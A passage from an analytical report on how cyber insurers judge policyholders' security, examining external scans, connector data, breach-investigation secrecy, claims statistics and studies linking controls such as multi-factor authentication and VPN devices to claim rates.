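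In 2026, insurers had a new reason to monitor. Hoffman and Uddagiri cite figures from Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, showing that the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to roughly zero in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative figure means that attackers typically struck before a patch existed. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a technical preview of Claude Mythos, an AI model that can turn software flaws into working attacks. Coalition argued that few people had been able to do this work, which took specialists weeks or months, and that more companies would be worth targeting once attacks took less effort. It said insurers could no longer base underwriting on a yearly questionnaire.

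Other insurers reacted less dramatically. In May, Snape's *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* reported that some were using AI-powered scanning tools and relying less on long questionnaires. Beazley, however, was asking clients new questions about how they used AI and how closely people supervised it. An executive at Cowbell, an insurer that sells monitoring, warned that some competitors lacked the technology to keep up. In an assessment published by Airmic, the broker WTW found no evidence that Mythos had immediately changed prices or policy terms. Most claims of a revolution in underwriting come from companies that would profit from one, and nobody seems to have surveyed how many insurers changed their underwriting.

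It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. On Mandiant's figures, the gap had closed two years before Mythos appeared. In an interview published in *Attackers Are Logging In, Bitdefender Says* (Hinton, 2026), Richard De La Torre of the security vendor Bitdefender attributed the speed mostly to ordinary automation.

Fast attacks limit what monitoring can achieve. De La Torre described flaws in a backup product called AhsayCBS that became public on 4 October 2026. Bitdefender saw the first attacks around 7 October, but the maker did not release complete fixes until 12 October. An insurer that monitored its policyholders could have told them on the first day that they were running the product. They could have disconnected it or restricted access, but no company could have installed a complete fix before the attacks began. A scan on 8 October would have shown much the same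 results for careful and careless users.

### What stays out of sight

Many intruders don't need a software flaw. A criminal can buy an employee's password and log in through the company's normal remote-access page, which has nothing visibly wrong with it from outside. How much harm follows depends on things an external scan can't see: whether the company has divided its network into segments, so that someone on a sales laptop can't reach the customer database; how many accounts have administrator privileges; and whether the company keeps logs that would reveal the intruder and has someone reading them. Insurance Journal (2020) similarly objected that most major attacks involve moving from system to system inside a network and acquiring privileges along the way.

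Other measures leave no trace on the internet. An external scan can't show whether a company checks the backgrounds of its system administrators, or whether a visitor could walk into its server room. It also can't reach a computer that the company keeps offline. A company that moves its most sensitive files to such a computer may spend a lot of money and become much safer without changing its rating. It could raise the rating more cheaply by correcting a few settings on its website.

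Seymour and Woods called the problem a "streetlight effect", after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. They said there is "only so much" that external scans can show, which is a notable admission in a presentation on behalf of Coalition, whose business depends heavily on scans.

The limits of external scans also affect research. Seymour and Woods listed seven insurance-industry studies of which security measures are associated with fewer claims or incidents, and six of them used scan data. Such studies can show that patching and exposed remote-access devices are important, but they can't show the importance of a company's logging quality, however much it matters. If insurers then reward the measures these studies favor, companies will have a reason to focus on what scans can detect.

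Scans can still provide indirect evidence about security measures they can't detect. A company that leaves obvious problems on its public website may well neglect its internal network too. This inference is reasonable if the company isn't thinking about its rating, but weaker if it knows that customers and insurers are watching, because it can fix the website without improving the internal network.

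### Data from inside the network

Seymour and Woods suggested "new streetlights", meaning data that insurers get directly from technology vendors. Insurers call this inside-out data. Most companies already use cloud services and security products that record how their systems are set up. If an insurer could read those records, it wouldn't have to infer the state of the network from outside or rely on the applicant's description.

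An insurer needs the policyholder's permission to look inside its systems. Cowbell offers connectors that link its rating system to services such as Amazon's cloud and Microsoft 365. They read settings, including whether the company uses multi-factor authentication and how it patches its software. Cowbell says it had more than 30 connectors by March 2025, including some to products that scan internal systems for vulnerabilities, protect laptops or manage employees' logins. Coalition offers similar links and says it also collects logs from inside the networks of customers who agree. Google Cloud lets customers send participating insurers a report that compares their cloud settings with a recognised security standard.

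Access of this kind could settle questions that a form leaves open. Before ICS's policy began, for example, a connection to its login system could in principle have listed the accounts without a second factor. It could also have shown whether someone switched off the second-factor requirement a month later.

An insurer learns only about the systems a policyholder connects. A company might link its well-run Microsoft 365 account and leave out an old server in a branch office. Systems it built itself may have no connector, and connectors don't make staff vetting, locked doors or offline computers any easier to check. Companies also have a security reason to refuse to connect their systems, because a detailed record of their weaknesses would be useful to anyone who broke into the insurer. Bitdefender customers can choose to pass its internal reports to their insurers, but an insurer that receives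 only the reports a client wants to share may get a flattering selection.

An insurer could treat refusal as a bad sign, on the assumption that companies with good security would be happy to show it. But the incentives appear to be mild. Cowbell has advertised a 5% premium credit to eligible policyholders who activate at least one connector. On a £20,000 premium, that is £1,000 a year, which a cautious company could easily give up for reasons unrelated to the quality of its security.

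No one seems to have published a count of how many insurers use inside-out data or how many policyholders share it. Google Cloud began offering it to Munich Re and Allianz in 2021 (Carrier Management, 2021). But Monica Shokrai, who runs Google Cloud's insurance work, says in Insurance Post's *Insurtechs outpacing large insurers in using cloud cyber risk data* that large insurers still have no common understanding of how to use it and lag behind technology-focused newcomers.

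## What insurers learn from claims and breach investigations

After a breach, investigators work inside the victim's network to reconstruct what happened, which gives an insurer its best chance to learn what a form or a scan could not show. Insurers also keep records of past claims, which they can use to choose better questions and prices. But investigators rarely report to underwriters, and much of what they find never reaches them.

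### One claim, from notice to payment

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* describes a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company that held medical records. The company's security software stopped most of the encryption, but the attackers still copied the health information and Social Security numbers of more than 4 million people. The account covers the response and its cost, and interviews with people who handle such claims show how the process usually works.

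A forensic investigator quoted in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that the emergency numbers on many cyber policies connect victims directly to a law firm, bypassing the insurer. The lawyer, known in the industry as a breach coach, typically picks the forensic investigators and coordinates the rest of the response. Meanwhile, a claims specialist at the insurer opens a file. One specialist in Nurse and colleagues' focus group said the two urgent tasks were estimating what the claim will cost, so that the insurer can set money aside, and finding out whether the policy covers it. An insurer can often do both without knowing exactly how the attackers got in.

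In the Chubb case, a forensic team examined the attack while data specialists identified the people whose records the attackers had copied, so that the company could notify them and the regulators. Chubb says the company had unpatched vulnerabilities that were "potentially exploited". Either the investigation did not settle whether the attackers used them, or Chubb did not publish the answer. Chubb's advisers helped the company fix the flaws, so at least some of the insurer's staff knew about them.

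Chubb eventually reimbursed $4.7 million. Notifying people cost $2.4 million and monitoring their credit cost $1.2 million, so about three quarters of the total depended on how many people's records the company held. The remaining $1.1 million presumably went to other costs, including lawyers and investigators. An underwriter who saw only these payments would learn almost nothing about the security that failed, though they would learn a lot about the cost of losing 4 million records.

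Claims staff who know the details of an attack may lack a good place to record them. Participants in Nurse's study said they stored claims in a standard market platform with no easy way to note the type of attack or the malicious software involved. They shared those details by other means, such as email, which made it hard to search past incidents or work out which attacks had hit clients most often that year.

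Insurers can probably settle most claims without comparing the application with the policyholder's network. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurance companies, cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses reported by policyholders fell within their cover. The insurers in the Cottage Health and ICS disputes had a strong reason to make the comparison, but such disputes appear to be exceptions.

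### Why investigators avoid writing things down

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods carried out 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others involved in breaches. They found that insurers almost never receive written findings from the investigators whose bills they pay, mainly because lawyers worry about lawsuits.

People who sue a company in an American court can usually demand its internal documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and it can extend to a consultant whom the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity protects documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. A forensic report is therefore easier to withhold from the other side if a lawyer commissioned it than if the IT department did, so lawyers sign the contract with the forensic firm, join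 the important calls and limit who at the company hears the findings.

These precautions don't always work. After courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to hand over investigators' reports, many lawyers concluded that it was safest not to have a report written. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always asked for a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

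When investigators do write a report, lawyers help shape it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers were also more willing to allow a report if the victim's security had been good than if it had been very poor. This would seriously bias any attempt to verify security effort from these reports, even by an insurer that collected all of them, because the companies that had made the least effort would be the least likely to have one.

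Some lawyers also influence assessments that companies commission before any breach. Schwarcz and colleagues heard from lawyers who toned down alarming findings, and from one who told the assessors to leave a terrible report in draft. A lawyer may also have softened the penetration test reports that a breach response specialist in Nurse's focus group suggested as an independent view of an applicant.

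Insurers usually get a phone call instead, in which the lawyer answers factual questions about the extent of the intrusion and the response so far. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take copies or photographs. One insurer called the process a "game of telephone" because the findings passed from the investigators through the client and its lawyer to the insurer.

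Lawyers said that giving an insurer the breach investigation report might waive its legal protection. Several thought courts would probably still protect it, but this was untested. Some also feared that the insurer would use the report to deny the claim or raise the premium. Insurers accept going without the report partly because they also pay for the lawsuits, and partly because clients might leave an insurer that demanded more. Insurers also add to the problem through their choice of lawyers, since the firms that get much of their work from insurers were especially likely to insist on having no final report.

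After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter's firm overhauled its pricing model and strategy, but the underwriter said "it was from my understanding and not from real data". The underwriter added that insurers often had to rely on instinct because lawyers shared so little about investigations. Another insurer said that most of its competitors wouldn't know how to read a forensic report or react to one. More disclosure might therefore improve underwriting only at insurers with enough technical staff to use it.

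Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and privilege works differently outside the United States. Nurse's UK-based participants said they had no problem getting data after an incident but did have trouble storing it. They may have meant the information needed to settle a claim, which is less than an underwriter would need to improve a model. That would fit the American interviews, in which claims staff were less interested in forensic reports than underwriters were.

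By 2022, some insurers had begun to push back. One refused to pay a claim until it received the investigators' report, which it eventually got. Another drafted a policy that would require clients to hand over everything the investigators wrote. A third talked to clients after paying their claims, expecting them to be frank once they had nothing to lose. Clients often stayed guarded, with good reason, because the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies. Insurers may do better to employ the investigators directly. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes an in-house team that handles ransomware incidents for policyholders, although lawyers could still limit what such a team passes to underwriters.

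### What the 2026 claims reports contain

At-Bay sells insurance and security monitoring, mostly to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Willis, a broker with many large clients, published *Getting value from cyber insurance* (2026). Both companies' reports, like Chubb's, also advertise the publisher's services. They measure claim frequency (how often policyholders claim) and severity (the average cost of a claim).

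| | At-Bay | Chubb | Willis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | More than 100,000 policy-years | Claims in several regions | About 5,500 claims from more than 95 countries |
| Period | 2021 to early 2026 | 2020 to 2025 | 2013 to January 2026 |
| Frequency | An index, with 2021 as 100 | Claims per 100 policies | Data breaches are the most common incident |
| Severity | $221,000 on average in 2025; $508,000 for ransomware | Averages by region and company size | $5.3 million for the average ransomware loss |

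The average ransomware loss is about ten times higher in Willis's data than in At-Bay's. Willis's larger clients probably explain much of the gap, but a few enormous losses can also greatly raise an average. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the largest loss in Willis's data exceeded $500 million. In a sample of 200 ransomware losses, that one event would add $2.5 million to the average.

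At-Bay's figures are also hard to reconcile. It says a third of ransomware claims involved business interruption and cost $510,000 on average, while the rest averaged $168,000. That implies an overall average of about $282,000, well below the $508,000 it reports for all ransomware claims. At-Bay doesn't explain the difference, though it may arise because the higher figure includes actuaries' estimates of costs still to come.

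Claim frequency can rise without any change in security. At-Bay's index rose 7% in 2025, to 150, largely because third-party liability claims increased by 70%. About a third of those liability claims alleged that tracking tools on a company's website violated a California privacy law, and no intruder was involved. Chubb says that medium-sized and large companies in Europe claim less often than those in the United States mainly because they face fewer lawsuits.

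Chubb also finds that small companies in the two regions claim about equally often, and infers that their security is similar. But it counts American companies as small if their revenue is below $100 million, while its European limit is about $10 million. Larger companies generally claim more often, so similar claim rates across such different groups are weak evidence of similar security.

A fall in claims is just as difficult to interpret. Both At-Bay and Chubb recorded fewer claims in 2022. Chubb credits its clients' better security, while At-Bay has attributed the fall partly to the war in Ukraine, which disrupted criminal groups in Russia and Ukraine. Both explanations may be partly right, but a verifier could treat the fall as evidence of greater effort only to the extent that it came from better security rather than fewer attacks.

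### What claims data leave out

Most insurers have few claims to learn from. If an insurer has 5,000 policyholders, 2% of them claim each year, and a fifth of the claims involve ransomware, it gets 20 ransomware claims a year. Even if the risk stayed the same and attacks were independent, next year's total could easily fall anywhere between 11 and 29 by chance. Dividing the 20 claims by industry and firewall brand would leave only one or two in many groups. Real attacks also come in clusters, which makes the totals even less predictable. One criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025.

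Insurers can learn more from claims than they once could. Seymour and Woods note that insurers used to sell cyber cover mainly to large companies, whose complicated networks had little in common. Ransomware gangs attack companies of every kind, so insurers now have more claims, and more of these come from firms that are easier to compare.

Attackers' methods change while insurers gather evidence about them. Attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to a company's network remotely, in 38% of At-Bay's ransomware cases in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. An underwriter studying the 2024 claims would have known that VPNs were risky, but At-Bay says it had no strong evidence that criminals deliberately targeted particular brands until July 2025, when Akira began a campaign against SonicWall devices. By then, many of the affected companies would already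 have had a policy for the year.

Insurers and brokers also classify incidents differently. Insurance Journal reports that attacks on vendors made up 42% of Willis's ransomware notifications but only 5% of the cost. At-Bay counts attacks on a client's vendors or customers separately, as "indirect ransomware". The same attack on a payroll supplier would therefore increase Willis's ransomware count but not At-Bay's. Categories can also hide a cause. Willis says that AI does not yet appear as a separate driver of claims but makes existing threats such as ransomware worse. If the claims file records only a fraudulent email, a later reader can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

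The retention removes small losses from the data. Suppose two companies each suffer ten incidents costing $20,000 each. The company with a $10,000 retention may file ten claims, while the one with a $50,000 retention has no reason to file any and so looks safer. The policy limit also hides part of the largest losses. At-Bay's biggest business interruption claim in 2025 stopped at $5 million, the client's limit, and At-Bay believes the true loss was probably much higher.

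Lawsuits can add to the cost of a claim months or years later, so insurers have to estimate part of the cost of their most recent claims. At-Bay had to go back to its 2023 and 2024 claims to find out how often incidents led to class actions. It found that 6% of ransomware cases and 4% of data breaches did.

Claims data also miss intrusions that nobody notices, which skews them towards extortion. Criminals must contact their victims to collect a ransom, even if, like the group PEAR, they steal data without encrypting anything.

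### Attempts to pool claims

Insurers could overcome some of these limits by combining their records. Nurse and colleagues asked their 12 participants about an industry-wide shared dataset, and none thought it would work or felt comfortable contributing. An underwriter saw the firm's data as a competitive advantage that it had taken risks to build. An actuary said that some clients don't want their brokers to share information even with reinsurers, adding that "people are insanely protective". Another objection was that the industry wasn't ready to record companies' systems and security measures in a standard way because they differ so much.

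Before that discussion, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies had published an open format for recording exposure to cyber losses, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had called for insurers to use common terms when they assess risk. Shared terms make it easier to pool data, but they don't give a market leader any reason to help its rivals. The focus group met around 2020 and attitudes may have changed since, but in 2024 Seymour and Woods still complained that traditional insurers did not run or share analyses of their data. Seymour and Woods listed partnerships with government only as a possibility, followed by a question mark.

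Brokers can partly avoid the problem because their clients buy from many insurers. But even Willis's collection, which covers 13 years of changing technology, averages only about 420 claims a year across more than 95 countries.

Governments have trouble collecting the same information. One regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers hold back because they believe sharing with one agency means sharing with all. As of 2023, US federal law limited the legal risks of sharing with particular federal bodies in only two narrow settings. One law firm in the study never gave regulators documents and answered their questions orally.

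Two exceptions suggest that companies provide written evidence when the body asking for it controls something they can't easily do without. After a breach of payment card data, the card industry's rules require the company to let a certified investigator examine it and share the findings with the industry's standards council. A state insurance regulator said it could usually make insurers disclose their own breaches, because it could threaten to revoke their licences. An insurer with competitors usually has much less power over the companies it covers.

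### How attackers got in

Despite these gaps, claims data can show which weaknesses attackers actually used. In At-Bay's 2025 data, email was the entry point for 52% of claims that began with a cyberattack, remote access for 24%, and a vendor or client for 14%. For ransomware claims, however, remote-access services were the entry point in 87% of cases, and email in none. An underwriter who knew only that email started most claims might concentrate on phishing training and miss the main route for the most expensive attacks. These percentages depend on the quality of the investigations, and At-Bay doesn't say how often investigators failed to find the entry point.

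Claims also let an insurer check whether a security measure worked during an attack. About 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection and response software, which watches laptops and servers for suspicious activity, and could truthfully have said so on an application form. According to At-Bay, the only victims that avoided full encryption also had specialists monitoring the software's alerts around the clock. At-Bay sells such monitoring and says that none of its monitoring customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. But it doesn't say how many victims avoided full encryption, or whether Akira encrypted any companies that other firms were monitoring, so the comparison can't show how much monitoring helps.

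But the timing of the attacks makes the explanation plausible. Two thirds took place at night or on a weekend, and many went from entry to ransomware within hours or minutes. An underwriter who knew this would have good reason to ask applicants who responds to the software's alerts at night and on weekends, as well as whether they have the software.

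## How well underwriting evidence predicts breaches

The second premise is that companies that look better to an underwriter go on to suffer fewer or less harmful breaches. Forms, scans and claims records help a verifier only if this is true. Until recently, researchers could say little about whether it is. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed academic studies of cyber losses and asked which security measures effectively reduce harm. They concluded that "actionable answers are unavailable based on current evidence".

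Simple comparisons can be misleading. Companies that spend more on security or install more updates can appear to suffer more compromises. A bank, for example, spends more than a bakery partly because more criminals try to break into it. When researchers accounted for each organisation's threats and exposure, better security was associated with fewer compromises, especially if they had measured security in several ways.

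Three years later, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Academics had relied on the few breaches that become public, but by 2023 insurers, brokers and security firms were publishing analyses of private claims data. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, and looked for measures that ranked highly in several. The top measure was reducing the attack surface (the systems and services an attacker can reach), followed by installing patches quickly. They also concluded that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

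The question was still open a year later, when the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) listed the inability to compare security interventions as one of the field's two core problems. Most of the new evidence comes from companies that sell insurance, brokerage or security data.

### Questionnaire answers

Marsh McLennan, the group that owns the broker Marsh, published *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* in 2023. The paper compares organisations' answers to a self-assessment with hundreds of questions to later incidents in Marsh's US claims records. It uses records from November 2020 to November 2021, including some incidents that clients reported but that caused no insured loss. Of the organisations, 9.6% had an incident.

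For each security measure, Marsh calculated what it called signal strength:

signal strength = (share with an incident among those answering no) ÷ (share with an incident among those answering yes)

A value of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident as companies with it, and a value of 1 means that both groups were equally likely to have one.

| Security measure | Companies that had it | Signal strength |
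|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across systems (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Software that manages administrator privileges on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on laptops and other devices | 82% | 2.23 |
| A security monitoring team, in-house or hired | 88% | 2.19 |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
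| Multi-factor authentication in all three places Marsh asked about | Not given | 1.44 |

The hardening result is less certain than it looks because it depends on the 4% of companies that answered no. If the overall incident rate applies to this question, about 45% of those companies had an incident, compared with 8% of the rest. Marsh does not give the number of companies, but in a sample of 500, only 20 would have lacked hardening tools, and nine of those would have had an incident. If seven had had an incident instead of nine, the signal strength would have been about 4.3.

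Marsh also tested each measure on its own, so the figure for one measure can include the effects of others, or of the kind of organisation that adopts it. In education, 18.8% of organisations had an incident, about twice the average, and only 16% managed administrator privileges in the way Marsh asked about, compared with 35% overall. Part of the apparent benefit of managing privileges may therefore come from the lower incident rate outside education.

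The patching results suggest something similar. A seven-day target for high-severity flaws had a signal strength of 2.19, but the same target for the more serious critical flaws had only 1.57. Fixing the less serious flaws is unlikely to be more useful, but a company that fixes even these quickly is probably diligent in general, and the question may simply identify such companies. That would make it a good question for an underwriter, but Marsh McLennan claimed more than the method could show when it announced a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk in a press release.

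Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) updated the earlier results in August 2025, using answers from thousands of organisations. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident than companies that did not. On the scale used in 2023, that would be a signal strength of about 1.15, lower than anything in the earlier top ten. Rehearsals still ranked fifth, behind hardening, security software on devices, monitoring and staff training. The newswire copy of Marsh McLennan's release omits hardening and ranks rehearsals fourth, so an underwriter should probably not read much into the exact order.

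Yes-or-no questions may also be losing their value because so many companies now answer yes. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies in Marsh's data with security software on their devices rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and adoption of multi-factor authentication approached 90% to 100%. If 97 of 100 applicants give the same answer, an insurer can use the question to identify the other three but not to rank the 97.

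Differences in how companies use a measure are more informative. In the 2025 data, each extra 25 percentage points of computers covered by security software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company that covers all its computers is 27% less likely to have a breach than one that covers a quarter of them. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that realistic, up-to-date training was more strongly associated with good outcomes than frequent training was.

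### Scans and security ratings

Marsh also tested ratings from Bitsight, which supplied data on 365,000 organisations. Marsh compared thousands of organisations that had reported a malicious attack to it between 2018 and 2021 with others that had not. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that the overall rating and 13 of its components correlated with incidents to a statistically significant degree. Patching speed had the strongest correlation of the components.

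The summary gives no effect sizes, and with so many organisations even a small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose half of the 365,000 had good ratings and half had bad ones, and 1.0% of the first half and 1.1% of the second had an incident. The difference would easily pass the usual statistical tests, but it would be almost useless for judging a company.

Gallagher Re's more informative *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) combined Bitsight's scan data with Gallagher Re's own records for more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries. Those companies had made over 1,000 claims above a size threshold. The study trained a machine-learning model to predict claims and sorted the companies into fifths by predicted risk. When the model used only scan data, companies in the highest-risk fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as those in the lowest-risk fifth. When it also used each company's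 revenue, industry, location and policy limit, the ratio rose to 6.93.

The model was much better at finding bad risks than at ranking the rest. Gallagher Re says the model struggled to distinguish among the strongest 80% of companies, and those with the best external security did not claim materially less often than those with only good security. A company therefore could not use such a score to prove that its security was excellent. This is acceptable to an insurer, which mostly wants to avoid the worst risks. Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth of companies would have reduced the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, by 16.35%. If that is a relative reduction, an insurer paying out 60 cents of every premium dollar would have paid out about 50.

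Much of what the model used had little to do with security effort. Revenue was the best single predictor, as it had been in the 18 months of claims that Gallagher (2022) analysed. The second best was the number of internet addresses a company had. Larger companies have more systems to attack, more staff to deceive and more money to extort. Companies were also more likely to claim if Bitsight's staff had helped compile their list of addresses by hand, instead of leaving it to software. This is not itself a security weakness, but it may identify companies that are complicated or that many of Bitsight's customers ask about.

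Woods and Seymour describe a study of web-hosting companies that also found size to be important. The number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The study measured abuse such as phishing sites, which may never cost the host anything, so these percentages could be different for insurance claims.

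### Exposed VPN devices

Some of the largest differences in claim rates concern the devices that run a company's VPN. Seymour and Woods report that Coalition's policyholders with a Cisco ASA device visible on the internet were 4.7 times as likely to claim as others. A year earlier, the figure for Fortinet devices was about three times. At-Bay found that policyholders running their own Cisco ASA or Citrix VPNs were 11 times as likely to claim as those with a cloud VPN or none. The slides do not give the number of companies in each group.

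Woods, who now works for Coalition, described a more recent analysis in a podcast from the security firm Team Cymru, *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*. Among Coalition's 100,000 policyholders, those with Cisco ASA devices filed claims about five times as often as their peers. The pattern was similar for those with Fortinet, SonicWall or Citrix devices.

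These correlations have better support than most because investigators can trace individual attacks to the devices. In Coalition's forensic reports, half of ransomware incidents began at a VPN or firewall. However, 40–60% of those intrusions used stolen logins rather than a flaw in the device. Criminals may also concentrate on popular brands, just as they write more malicious software for Windows than for Macs. And a company that still runs its own VPN hardware may also have an ageing network.

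An underwriter can charge a company more for using a Cisco ASA device without knowing which explanation is right. But someone verifying effort can't treat the device as evidence of carelessness, because its owner may patch it within hours and check every login. A company with a cloud VPN may look safer because its supplier does that work.

Underwriting can also change the correlations it relies on. Seymour and Woods point out that once insurers discover a risky product, they avoid companies that use it or require extra protection. The users they still insure are then safer than average, so the product looks like a weaker predictor of breaches in the next year's data.

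### The multi-factor puzzle

Multi-factor authentication stopped nearly all takeovers in the research on single accounts described earlier, but it ranked last among the eleven controls compared in Marsh's 2023 results. Woods found no measurable reduction in risk from it for whole organisations in Coalition's claims data.

Marsh's explanation is that the control works only if a company applies it everywhere, and most companies probably have some of the exceptions described earlier. Forensic firms and law enforcement officials on NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* reported in early 2026 that attackers also routinely get around weak versions of the control. In Marsh's 2025 data, companies with phishing-resistant versions were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker ones, which fits this account, although the difference is small.

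Wrong answers would weaken the association further. Suppose companies with full multi-factor authentication have a 3% chance of an incident and companies without it have a 9% chance, so the true ratio is 3. If 30% of the companies that answer yes don't really have it, the yes group's average risk is 4.8%, and the ratio in the data would fall to about 1.9.

Attackers also have ways in that don't involve logging in to an account. By Coalition's figures, between 20% and 30% of ransomware incidents began with stolen logins at a VPN or firewall. If multi-factor authentication had stopped every one of these and nothing else, it would have cut ransomware by the same proportion, for a signal strength of roughly 1.25 to 1.43. That is close to Marsh's 1.44, but the match may be luck, because many of Coalition's policyholders already had multi-factor authentication, which lowers the share of attacks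 left for it to prevent, and because it can also stop attacks that start with a stolen email login. The calculation does show that a control can work almost perfectly against one kind of attack and still have a modest effect on claims.

Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average account holder. Hijacking an employee's phone number to intercept a code is worth the effort when the target is a large company.

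But gaps, wrong answers and other routes can only pull the signal strength down towards 1, so they can't explain why two of Marsh's three questions on the subject scored below 1. Companies that required a second factor for administrator accounts, or for their most sensitive data, had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, with signal strengths of 0.85 and 0.84. Only the question about remote logins scored above 1, at 1.25. The low scores may be due to chance. They may also arise because attractive targets have more reason to require a second factor, or because insurers accept companies without one when their risk is otherwise low.

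An insurer's choice of customers can hide the benefit of a security control. Suppose multi-factor authentication halves every company's risk of a claim, from 4% to 2% if its security is otherwise ordinary and from 2% to 1% if it is otherwise excellent. An underwriter accepts any company that has the control, but accepts companies without it only if the rest of their security is excellent. If a fifth of the policyholders with the control also have otherwise excellent security, the average risk among all policyholders with it is 1.8%, compared with 2% among those without it. The insurer's records would then show almost no benefit from a control that halves risk. This could well have affected Marsh's results, because insurers were making multi-factor authentication a condition of cover at about that time.

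General diligence should have the opposite effect and make the control look better than it is. Woods and Seymour cite a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A second login step doesn't help a company restore its files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways. This makes the small benefit Marsh found more surprising.

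Incomplete use and the variety of attack routes are probably the main explanations, because technical evidence supports both. Selection by insurers may explain some of the rest. To test the first two explanations, insurers could use data from inside policyholders' networks to compare companies by the share of accounts they protect, and count only the attacks that a second factor could have stopped.

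### What the correlations may really measure

Companies often buy security after a breach, so a study that doesn't record which came first can make the purchase look harmful. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found this pattern in an official survey of Israeli businesses. The paper studied 993 firms that knew of a government security guide published in 2017. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each firm took and whether it had to handle an attack in the previous year. In a simple analysis, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

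The researchers then looked for something that would lead a firm to take precautions before the attacks, and used whether the firm said it had fully implemented the government's guide. Of the 384 firms that said they had, 42% reported an incident, and they took 15.8 precautions on average. Of the other 609, 49% reported an incident, and they took 14.7 precautions on average. Dividing the seven-point difference by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a rough estimate of six percentage points less risk per precaution. In their full analysis, which also adjusted for size, industry and internet use, the researchers estimated that taking 18 precautions instead of 13 lowered the chance of an incident from 81% to 58% for large firms that used cloud services.

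This is better evidence that effort reduces risk than any of the insurance studies provide, and it comes from people with no policies or ratings to sell. But firms that follow a guide of more than 140 pages may also have more careful staff or better managers. The survey can't rule this out, and the method would count any benefit from them as an effect of the precautions. The outcome also included attempted attacks that the firm had to deal with, so a firm that was good at noticing attempts would have reported more of them. Only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident said it caused harm.

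Claims can also become more frequent while security improves, as Chubb said of its clients in an earlier claims report. Comparing companies within the same year avoids part of this problem, but some industries may attract new attackers sooner than others.

Using a security product can be a sign that a company is at higher risk. *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024), Risk & Insurance's account of the Gallagher Re study, reports that companies using one brand of email filter were more likely to make a claim. Gallagher Re suggested that these companies might have set the filter up badly or that the filter might be failing. The companies might also have bought it because they were already receiving more malicious email than others.

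Almost everyone who publishes these studies sells related products or services. Bitsight sells the ratings that Marsh and Gallagher Re tested, Gallagher Re sells tools built on scan data, and Okta, which sells login security, worked with Marsh's research centre on a study of the value of login security. Companies are less likely to publish a study if it shows that their own product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour take some reassurance from evidence that favours routine work, such as patching, over particular products. This is only partly reassuring, because Coalition and Bitsight sell services that tell companies what to patch and which systems are exposed.

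A model that fits past claims well may still predict poorly, because a flexible model can fit patterns that occur by chance in one data set. Researchers therefore need to test it on companies or years that weren't used to build it. Marsh's 2023 study reports no such test. Gallagher Re says its model separated profitable from unprofitable business on previously unseen data, which is a strength. It also resampled its data many times to measure how much the results varied by chance, but resampling old claims can't show how a model will perform once criminals change their methods. Gallagher Re found that open ports had become less important since its 2022 study, while weaknesses in mobile apps had become more important.

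The most convincing test would be to score companies at the start of a year, seal the scores, and have an independent team compare them with the year's incidents. Ideally, it would include companies that insurers had turned down, because a study of only policyholders can't show whether the rejected applicants were worse risks.

### Pricing a pool and judging one firm

Insurers can reply that most of these objections don't matter to them, because they need to know which companies will cost more to insure, and a stable correlation is enough for that. A car insurer may charge 19-year-olds more without knowing whether they crash because of inexperience, recklessness or old cars. Guo and colleagues found that features such as customer reviews improved predictions of publicly reported incidents, and a cyber insurer could use these features even if nobody knew why they worked.

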